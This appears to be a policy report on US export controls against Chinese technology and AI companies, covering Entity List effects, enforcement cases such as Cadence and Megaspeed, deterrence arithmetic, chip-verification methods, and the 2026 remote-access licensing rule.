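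Inspur differs because it mainly supplies computing equipment to other companies. The parent company's listing in 2023 did not automatically cover the server subsidiary, whose revenue rose by 74 per cent in 2024. Inspur's American affiliate, Aivres, stayed off the list because BIS cannot list US persons, and it continued to sell servers containing Nvidia chips. The growth in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how Inspur would manage without American parts.

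Zhipu received the most visible help. Within months of its addition to the US Entity List, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about 1.8 billion yuan in the company, nearly six times its 2024 revenue but less than its loss of 3 billion yuan that year. In January 2026 it raised more than $500 million in Hong Kong. Not all of this money was compensation, because state investors had backed Zhipu before it was added to the Entity List and Chinese cities were competing to attract AI companies.

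Zhipu's models remained competitive. GLM-5, released in February 2026, was the highest-ranked openly available model on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch. Zhipu also said that it had trained a separate image model entirely on Huawei's chips. But in January 2026 it restricted new subscriptions to its coding service because it did not have enough computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted to use it.

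### Slower companies or stronger substitutes

One reading is that the list slowed these companies by denying them inputs. SMIC's costly production, Huawei's limited output and the fall in patents at firms that had worked with Americans support this reading. The other is that the list gave the Chinese government a reason to support these companies and gave them a reason to buy from each other. iFlytek's move to Huawei's chips, SMIC's orders from Huawei and the one-year rise in subsidies fit that reading.

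Export restrictions can both weaken Chinese technology companies and strengthen their domestic suppliers, because the effects may come at different times. A company that loses its best supplier loses capacity at once, whereas the domestic supplier that wins the order may take years to improve. Cao and colleagues found signs of both effects. After a sanctions listing, Chinese firms in fields that used the sanctioned technology filed fewer patents, while firms in fields that supplied ideas to it filed slightly more.

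China was also trying to replace foreign technology before any of these listings. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its *Made in China 2025* industrial plan in 2015. Supporting the second reading therefore requires evidence that domestic suppliers improved faster than they would have under these policies alone.

Comparing listed and unlisted Chinese AI developers would help separate the effect of listing from that of the nationwide restrictions on advanced chips, which both groups face. Moonshot, for example, was not on the list when BIS added Zhipu in January 2025. If Zhipu then fell behind similar unlisted developers in access to computing power and model quality, that would be evidence that listing slowed it. If it kept up with them while receiving more state money and switching to domestic chips sooner, that would favour the second reading. If unlisted rivals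 also bought domestic chips as a precaution, the comparison would understate the effect of listing.

For chipmakers, researchers would need figures on usable output, cost per chip and the share of equipment made in China, from before and after each listing. SMIC treats much of this as confidential. Relaxing the rules would offer another test. If listed companies returned to American suppliers as soon as they could, they had been using domestic products only out of necessity, but if they stayed with Chinese suppliers, the restrictions might have created lasting competitors.

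### Whether listed companies dropped the offending conduct

None of this shows whether the companies stopped doing what BIS had accused them of. The public evidence is thin:

| Company | Conduct BIS cited | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE | Exports to Iran | No known new shipments, and monitors inside the company |
| Huawei | Evading sanctions on Iran | Conviction for earlier conduct, little evidence about later conduct |
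| SMIC | Links to the military | Denies the links, with no independent check |
| SenseTime | Surveillance in Xinjiang | Sold its stake in a Xinjiang joint venture before the listing |
| iFlytek | Surveillance in Xinjiang | No independent check |
| Inspur | Acquiring US goods for the military | No independent check |
| Zhipu | Helping the military with AI | Denies the accusation, with no independent check |

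ZTE is the clearest case of a company changing its conduct, but the Entity List did not cause the change. ZTE broke its promises after leaving the list and accepted outside control only under the much harsher denial order.

SenseTime sold its stake in the Xinjiang joint venture in April 2019, six months before BIS listed the company. It may have been responding to criticism or trying to avoid a sanction. Its revenue from systems for city authorities fell from 2.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 1.1 billion in 2022. These systems include surveillance, but Chinese cities were short of money during the pandemic, so the decline does not show that SenseTime gave up the business on principle.

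Most listed companies are also unlikely to be removed from the list as a reward for changing. Albertson and colleagues describe removals as rare and often the result of clerical errors. Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network-monitoring equipment, changed its conduct when removal was a realistic prospect. BIS listed it in February 2024 because its products had helped Egypt's government censor the internet and monitor its critics. Sandvine replaced its leadership and began withdrawing from dozens of countries with poor human rights records, and BIS removed it that October. It had a large Western business to protect and no government compensating it for staying on the list.

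## Cases of enforcement against the diversion of AI chips

US rules can keep chips from a Chinese developer only if the companies that handle the chips obey them. US courts can rarely reach the developer, so enforcement against diversion mostly targets manufacturers, distributors and resellers.

### What BIS collects and how much it can check

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives these totals for export violations of every kind:

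| | Calendar 2024 | Calendar 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

BIS calls this an 18-fold increase in penalties, although its rounded figures make it about 20-fold. Much of the increase came from Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design tools, which accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025. The remaining $13 million is only slightly more than the 2024 figure. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that BIS imposed over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, but $252 million of that came from one settlement, with Applied Materials. Indictments rose by 45 per cent, which is better evidence of increased effort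 because one large case cannot distort the count as much.

Most BIS enforcement has little to do with AI. In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), BIS investigations led to convictions of 65 people and companies, in cases that included firearms bound for Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela. For chips, the best public figure comes from a November 2026 joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Business Today reports that the departments had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

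Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that too many businesses had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business", but that this had changed dramatically, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Penalty totals cannot show whether he is right, because they measure what violators lost, often for conduct that ended years earlier. They can also rise either because BIS catches a larger share of violators or because violations become more common.

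BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks on all kinds of controlled exports in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. BIS had 25 such officers when it made its 2027 budget request, an average of about 65 checks each a year. A single data centre in the countries they cover may hold thousands of chips.

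BIS's enforcement branch had a budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025. Nvidia alone sold about $115 billion of data centre products in its financial year ending in January 2025. The branch's budget was equal to about 76 cents for every $1,000 of those sales, and it also had to cover enforcement for all other dual-use exports. The comparison exaggerates the gap because many of Nvidia's chips went to American customers and needed no export check.

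Enforcement funding rose to $122 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $235 million to $450 million and fund 1,077 posts, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Summaries of the request put the enforcement share at either $255 million or $301 million. The request would raise the number of officers abroad to more than 65. Avellar and Grunewald think even this budget would leave BIS short of resources. *Export Controls* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, also urged the Commerce Department to improve its workforce planning.

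### Cadence

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because the military university was using American components in supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons research. Cadence kept selling the university design tools under another name until September 2020. According to BIS's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025), the company admitted 56 violations in this period, involving $45.3 million of exports.

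Cadence had a compliance system, and its export control officer told staff about the listing the day it happened. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes how employees of the Chinese subsidiary then hid the customer's identity from colleagues, including compliance staff. Employees involved in the sales earned commissions for meeting quotas, which gave them the same conflict of interest as Norvane's sales director. The Justice Department charged the company, but its announcement mentions no charges against individual employees.

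In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties. Each authority credited payments made to the other, so with the $95 million BIS penalty Cadence owed a little more than $140 million in total, about 3 per cent of its 2024 revenue. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that BIS suspended half of its penalty until Cadence paid the criminal fine, and required two external audits.

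The 2025 penalty cannot have ended Cadence's sales, because the company had stopped them more than four years earlier. Cadence dropped the university in 2020 because of who the customer was, and an internal review led it to stop supplying a related company in March 2021. Fear of a penalty may have influenced those decisions, but so may the compliance department's belated discovery of who the customer was. Any deterrent effect of the penalty would have to appear in Cadence's later conduct or at other companies.

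Almost ten years passed between Cadence's first violation and the penalty. The law normally gives the authorities five years to bring a case, but Cadence agreed to pause that time limit while they investigated. A less cooperative company might have escaped liability for its older sales. BIS's head of enforcement has asked Congress to extend the limit to ten years.

### How likely a penalty has to be

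Peters (2026), the official in charge of export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February that the maximum financial penalty under the export control law was twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever was higher. He considered this too low to deter violators.

Suppose that a reseller diverts $300 million of AI servers and makes a profit of 20 per cent, or $60 million. The maximum penalty is $600 million. Let q be the chance that the authorities both detect the offence and impose that penalty, which is p × s in the extended formula. A reseller who cares only about the average result will hold back if

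$60m < q × $600m

so q must be greater than 10 per cent. The size of the deal makes no difference, because profit and penalty grow together. As long as the maximum is twice the value, the required chance is half the profit margin.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change to the example | Chance of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
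| The profit is 50 per cent | 25% |
| BIS imposes half the maximum | 20% |
| The penalty comes five years later, and the reseller discounts the future by 10 per cent a year | 16% |
| The authorities also confiscate the profit | 9% |
| Congress raises the maximum to four times the transaction's value | 5% |
| The reseller makes five such deals, and the authorities can prove only one | 50% |
| The reseller has only $50 million that the authorities can seize | No chance is high enough |

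The last row probably describes many small resellers. A company can lose no more than it owns, so one with few assets would still profit even if it were sure to be fined. Prison matters more in such cases, and the maximum sentence is 20 years. If the reseller would give up $250 million to avoid prison, the threat of prison and of losing the $50 million would deter it when the chance of punishment is above 20 per cent.

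Cadence's case is closer to the second row because software costs little to copy. If 80 per cent of its $45.3 million in sales was profit, it gained about $36 million. A penalty of $140 million would then deter only if the chance of paying it was above 26 per cent.

Nobody knows how likely a diversion is to be detected, because undetected diversions leave no record, but the profits can be roughly compared with the penalties. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At that rate, a year's diversion would be worth $4 billion and yield $800 million in profit at a 20 per cent margin. Fines alone would make this unprofitable on average only if the sellers eventually paid more than $800 million for each such year. In 2025 BIS counted $324 million in penalties for all goods,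 much of it for violations involving Cadence's design tools.

The comparison leaves out prison sentences, and penalties for recent diversion may still come. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that legislation pending in Congress could raise fines further. It also finds that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed, which may make honest mistakes more common while the fines for them are rising.

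### The prosecutions over smuggled servers

The largest criminal case concerns servers that Super Micro, an American company, builds with Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the company, including a co-founder who was also an executive and board member. The indictment accuses them of conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations in court.

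The alleged scheme was worth about 20 times BIS's enforcement budget for 2026. If a court or BIS ever imposed a penalty of twice that value, it would total $5 billion, more than any individual defendant could be expected to pay. Prison is therefore the main threat to the people charged. Super Micro's incentive to prevent another case depends on how its customers, its suppliers and the government treat it.

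Other cases are smaller. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business and accused him of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators reconstructed these diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then the equipment had reached its destination, and convictions do not recover it.

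### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was one of Nvidia's larger customers. MeriTalk summarises the official chronology from the November 2026 joint statement, to which other reports add the later events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an inquiry into suspected diversion |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS and the Singapore authorities inspect the company; the Justice Department takes over the criminal investigation |
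| 15 November 2026 | Senator Maria Cantwell accuses Commerce of delaying restrictions |
| 17 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice publish their account of the inquiry |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

The other six include Megaspeed's owner, several affiliates in Southeast Asia and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. According to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba's $4.2 Bn Deal Lands Its Singapore Unit On US Blacklist*, Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. A person familiar with the arrangement said such prepayments are common in the data centre industry.

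Alibaba called the listing a mistake, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to challenge the decision. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and the joint statement announced no criminal charges against it. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that an Entity List entry is a trade measure and does not prove a crime. Singapore is continuing its own investigation.

Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed a month after Commerce asked for its records and 17 months before the listing in November 2026. If the request prompted the decision, an investigation changed a supplier's conduct before the government had sanctioned anyone. Nvidia says the decision was its own, and it may have had other reasons. A study that dated the sanction from the listing would miss the loss of Megaspeed's most important supplier.

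#### The dispute over the delay

Officials disagreed in public about why the listing took so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that "commerce has the pen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Commerce denied a press report that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it at the White House. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, welcomed the listing but asked Commerce to explain the delay. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce.

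The delay would count as shielding if officials had postponed the listing to spare Megaspeed or Nvidia, but the public evidence does not show that they did. BIS had added no companies to the list since October 2025, so the delay may have been part of a general pause. The affiliates rule was on hold during the same period because of the trade truce with China. Investigators may also have wanted to avoid disrupting a criminal case. Records of when each department proposed the listing, and what else it proposed that year, would help distinguish these explanations. If Commerce held up every proposed listing, special treatment for one company would be unlikely.

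#### How far the listing binds

Experts also disagree about what the listing changed. BIS will presume denial of licence applications for American goods, software and technology. But TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, and American rules cover foreign-made goods only under special provisions. When BIS listed Inspur's subsidiaries and other companies in March 2025, it applied one such provision, the foreign direct product rule, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It did not include that rule in Megaspeed's entry.

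Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that without it the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and Megaspeed's applications under that rule would now face a presumption of denial. On this reading, the omission matters mainly for less powerful chips and networking equipment made abroad.

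Tom's Hardware has the stronger case on advanced chips, because the separate worldwide rule applies whether or not the buyer is on the list. McGuire's objection is still relevant because it is unclear why BIS used a narrower measure than before, though BIS may have made a mistake.

Megaspeed keeps the chips it already has under the listing, although it may find it harder to get spare parts and software updates. Malaysia could do more to limit their use. Its trade ministry said it would advise data centre operators not to provide space or services to the seven companies, and Megaspeed could not run its chips there without a building and electricity.

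### Nvidia's checks and its standing

Officials and industry critics say Nvidia should have noticed more of the diversion. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes their doubts about OBON, the Bangkok company that allegedly bought the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers. Running them would have taken about 100 megawatts of data centre space, which officials say OBON did not have. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. A former State Department official said he had never got a straight answer about how Southeast Asia could use so many chips.

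Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America, not a warning sign. It said that servers can help a new company raise money for data centre space, and that American companies follow the law as it is, not as critics wish it were. The authorities have never accused Nvidia of helping smugglers.

Both positions can be correct, because they concern different standards. Nvidia's legal liability depends on what it knew about a reseller's intentions. Under that standard, a buyer's lack of space is ambiguous evidence, since the buyer may be about to rent more. The critics want Nvidia to stop the sale until the buyer explains the shortage. Nvidia has a commercial reason to wait for clearer evidence, because it loses revenue by refusing honest customers and may face no penalty for supplying dishonest ones.

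Suppose that one in ten buyers like OBON is a smuggler, and that Nvidia makes $100 million in profit on each sale. Refusing ten of these buyers would cost Nvidia $1 billion and prevent one diversion. If a diversion would cost Nvidia nothing, it has no financial reason to refuse any of them. Refusing all ten would be worthwhile only if a penalty cost Nvidia more than $1 billion for each diversion. An inspection that identified the smuggler would cost far less than $1 billion.

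On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, while it investigated national security concerns raised in news reports. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the chair then said the board did not intend to bring him back. On 22 November, President Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and the board reinstated him the next day, the same day Megaspeed was listed. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) adds that senior government officials had given the board their views. Trump said the attorney general had assured him that officials knew of nothing to suggest Huang had broken the law.

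No authority had imposed a formal sanction on Huang or Nvidia, so the episode does not show how a sanction would affect their conduct. Huang's standing could still affect enforcement, because an official considering a penalty against Nvidia now knows that the president regards its chief executive as a "National Treasure", and may think a severe penalty is more likely to be overturned. But Trump also told the company to continue its internal investigation into export compliance.

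Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reports that the board created a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security, and began recruiting a chief compliance officer. These changes make somebody inside Nvidia responsible for questioning a sale. Their effect on conduct will depend on whether that person can refuse a large order. It would show in how many customers Nvidia turns away and how often its chips are later found to have been diverted.

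### Sellers face charges while users keep the computing power

In most of these cases the people facing penalties are different from those who received the equipment:

| Case | Who faces charges or penalties | Who received the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | The American supplier | A Chinese military university, already on the Entity List |
| Super Micro servers | Three people connected with the manufacturer | Buyers in China, according to prosecutors |
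| Servers worth $300 million | The owner of an American server business | Buyers in China, according to prosecutors |
| Megaspeed | Seven listed companies, with no charges announced | Still under investigation |

Bloomberg found that operators in western China were building data centres that could hold 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Its sources said US officials believe smugglers have brought in at least that many. Nvidia disputes that Chinese buyers need smuggled chips, saying Huawei's progress gives them an alternative.

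Large developers can also use restricted chips without importing them. In her letter of 15 November, Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Renting chips that were lawfully exported to another country is not necessarily diversion, and prosecuting smugglers would not have affected this supply. BIS did not announce a rule on such remote access until November.

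Penalties on sellers can still reduce what users get, by making sellers harder to find or more expensive. If the maximum penalty is twice the transaction's value, a seller who expects a 5 per cent chance of paying it needs a profit margin of at least 10 per cent to cover the risk. On a $300 million order, the buyer would then pay $30 million more for the same equipment, and a developer with state money may accept a much larger increase. The buyer's capacity falls only when the risk is too high for any seller to take, or when inspectors find the chips before they leave the country where they are allowed.

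### Checks that could raise the chance of detection

Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. Some establish where a chip is, others who the buyer is or what the computing power is for:

| Method | What it checks | Their rating of its effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a data centre | High |
| Measuring reply times | How far a chip can be from a known server | High |
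| Asking for a random chip back at short notice | Whether the buyer still has it | High |
| Remote video inspection | Which chips are in a data centre | Medium |
| Closer checks on ownership | Who controls the buyer | Medium |
| Audits of cloud providers | How much capacity each customer receives | Medium |
| Comparing stated use with the buyer's business | Whether the purchase makes sense | Low |
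| Tracing export documents | Whether sales went to authorised customers | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. The United States does not yet use reply times, short-notice returns or audits of cloud capacity to verify exports, so there are no records of how many diversions they would catch.

#### Location from reply times

Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a question and receives a signed reply after t milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip can be no further away than

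100 × t kilometres

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it, so the chip cannot be in China. A slow response is harder to interpret, because ordinary network traffic can also cause delay. The method requires no site visit, but it can locate only chips that are switched on and connected, so it gives little information about chips being shipped or stored.

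Nvidia already offers software that reports on the status of a customer's chips, but customers can decline to use it, including those it would be most useful to watch. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a mobile-network radio into the chip's package instead, so that replies bypass the customer's computers. In their simulations, nearly all honest replies fell within a range of 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to about 260 kilometres of uncertainty in the chip's location. The range on an ordinary 5G connection was more than ten times as wide. They have not built the device, and their simulated network had only one chip on each mobile cell. Even if the design works, it will not help to find chips already sold.

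#### Inspections and independent auditors

An inspector does not have to examine every chip. If a tenth of the chips in a data centre have gone missing, a random sample of 20 serial numbers will include at least one missing chip with a chance of

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

The calculation depends on an accurate list of which chips should be on site. BIS knows from licences and export filings what companies shipped, but it does not generally require them to keep an inventory of what remains on site. BIS already requires an inventory from data centres in a special programme for approved buyers, and could extend the requirement to others. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking credentials and testing whether equipment works.

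Because BIS has so few officers abroad, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that private auditors accredited by BIS could do much of the work. No such system exists yet. An auditor could inspect data centres or check whether an exporter had properly investigated its customers. Comparing OBON's order with its available electricity and floor space, for example, would not have required secret information.

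An auditor chosen and paid by the exporter has a reason to avoid awkward findings. The assessor that Facebook hired approved its privacy controls, whereas the monitor that a regulator placed inside Standard Chartered found serious faults, though two cases cannot settle whether who hires the auditor affects the findings. BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and repeating a sample of their inspections.

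Avellar and Grunewald would combine the methods, using reply times to monitor many chips cheaply and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Better verification would raise p, the chance of detection, but officials would still have to act on the findings. If p rose from 10 to 50 per cent but officials imposed the full penalty in only one detected case out of ten, the overall chance of receiving it would be 5 per cent, and the reseller in the $300 million example would still go ahead.

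## Licences as a means of controlling state-backed and well-connected AI developers

A licensing authority can restrain a powerful company by doing nothing, because the company needs approval before it gets what it applied for. Punishing a seller after discovering a diversion takes more resolve, since the seller loses nothing until officials act.

### How a licence differs from a fine

Unlike a fine for past conduct, a licence gives the authority control over something the company still needs. The authority can attach conditions, such as audits or limits on who may use the goods, and refuse the next licence if the company breaks them. ZTE, for example, accepted outside monitors when BIS controlled its supply of American parts.

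Suppose that Norvane needs a yearly licence for imported chips that bring it $400 million a year in profit. Its prohibited sales bring in $100 million. The foreign authority has a one in five chance of discovering them, and in half of those cases it would refuse the next three yearly licences. The expected penalty is

0.2 × 0.5 × (3 × $400m) = $120m

and Norvane gives up the sales. With the same chances of detection and enforcement, a fine would have to exceed $1 billion to have that effect. The trade ministry could also repay a fine, but it cannot make the chips.

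This leverage lasts only as long as Norvane needs the imported chips. If a domestic supplier improves until the imported chips are worth only $100 million a year more to Norvane than local ones, the expected penalty falls to $30 million and the sales resume. The authority also has little hold over chips it has already let through, so approving chips in small instalments preserves more leverage than approving one large order.

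Licences also give companies more reason to lobby. If a well-placed lobbyist can raise the chance of approval from 20 to 50 per cent, Norvane should be willing to pay up to

0.3 × $400m = $120m

for the help each year. Getting its original $40 million fine cancelled would be worth $40 million at most, and only once.

Licensing also lets officials bargain. A statute usually defines the offence and the maximum fine, but an official who decides applications case by case can ask for almost anything in return for approval, including investment, a share of the revenue or a favour in an unrelated dispute. Some of these demands reduce the risk that justified the control, but others only increase what the applicant has to give up.

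### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, US rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but did not clearly stop them from renting time on such chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

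An interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know that it gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore covered wherever it operates.

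TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

and the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

With newer chips the number is smaller. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough to exceed it.

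A developer staying just under the threshold could still train a model of the same generation as DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, without anyone needing a licence, but larger models would take impractically long to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. On 757 such chips, just under the threshold, the run would last about five months.

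The rule adds together the capacity of separate data centres that share work as a single system. It also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it has reason to know that the data centre's non-Chinese customer is training a model for a Chinese company.

#### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier has to find out whom the data centre serves and who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This partly removes the protection that sellers got from not asking questions when their liability depended on what they knew.

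The duty to obtain a licence continues after delivery. If a sale needs no licence, the supplier must still tell the recipient that serving covered companies above the threshold will require one later, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre operator that later starts serving those companies above the threshold must apply for the licence itself, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

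Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one after that date "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The practical threat is that an operator without a licence will find it hard to buy more chips.

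#### Five countries and the exemptions

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided that the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom.

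Holland & Knight also list a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. Other summaries mention only the five. The Emirates requirement may come from a different part of the rule, which restores older licence requirements for whole groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

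The restriction on data centres requires no licence for computing used only by a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content for users, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies rely on such systems, so the exemption covers a large part of the ordinary business of Chinese internet groups abroad.

#### Doubts about the law

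BIS maintains that part of this was already illegal. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China, and it now interprets that phrase to cover a data centre where such a company rents more than half of the computing power. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a Chinese group could rent up to 5,000 before the supplier needed a licence under BIS's reading of the older rule, compared with 757 under the new one.

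BIS has invited companies that, on this reading, broke the older rule to report themselves. Few companies probably expected to have to, given its earlier advice. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments contestable.

The authority for the new rule is also uncertain. BIS supported a bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, that would have given it power over cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the bill to have that power. If a court agreed, penalties would be less likely to survive a challenge, so ignoring the rule would carry less risk.

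Officials were also divided. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of attributing its own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which had written it and directed its release. A company with allies in only one department may therefore get less protection than it expects.

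In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia days earlier. The scandal may have sped up the rule's release, but officials are very unlikely to have drafted its 132 pages in that time.

### What the rule can and cannot detect

Under the rule, BIS will learn what suppliers and operators record about their customers, and it can punish them for lying or refusing to answer, but it will not see what the chips are computing.

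This should work well with a large operator that has a reputation to protect and needs to buy more chips every year. It will work less well with a customer that hides its owners behind a nominee, or with a local company that rents the chips and secretly trains a model for someone else. Reply times can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not who is using it.

Other gaps lie in the rule's design:

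- A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, and none would reach the threshold. It could not easily combine them to train a single large model, but it could run experiments or serve customers on them.
- A recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model. An inspector who arrives during the day may find the first, while the second runs at night.
- Data centres inside the United States are outside the rule's text, as National Law Review notes, because chips installed there have never been exported.

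A new method looks for evidence of restricted chips in the finished model instead of the data centre. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. If the method is reliable, it could expose a developer whose suppliers have kept no records. However, it works only on models with public weights, and it identifies the type of chip but not its location, so before November 2026 a developer that had rented Blackwell chips in another country could argue that it had broken no rule.

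There is little evidence yet about the rule's effects. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology group Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China". The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips.

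If Kress is right, Nvidia has little to gain from breaking the rule. In the expected-penalty formula, G is the extra profit from a prohibited sale, and it is close to zero when a lawful buyer will take the same chip at the same price. Nvidia should then comply even if enforcement is weak. Suppliers will have more to gain from breaking the rule if the shortage ends and they have to look for customers. Operators in Southeast Asia are already in that position, since many built data centres for Chinese tenants and may not find others.

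### Licences for the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to be just weak enough to sell to China without a licence under the rules of 2023. Over the next three years the US government changed its mind about such chips several times:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US tells Nvidia that the H20 now needs a licence for China, which stops sales |
| July 2025 | After Huang meets President Trump, Nvidia says officials have promised to grant licences |
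| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to give the government 15 per cent of revenue from licensed sales to China |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25 per cent share |
| January 2026 | BIS replaces the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the licensed chips |

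In nine months, the US government went from blocking the H20 chip to permitting the H200. The H200 is almost seven times as powerful by BIS's measure, total processing performance (15,832, compared with 2,368 for the H20).

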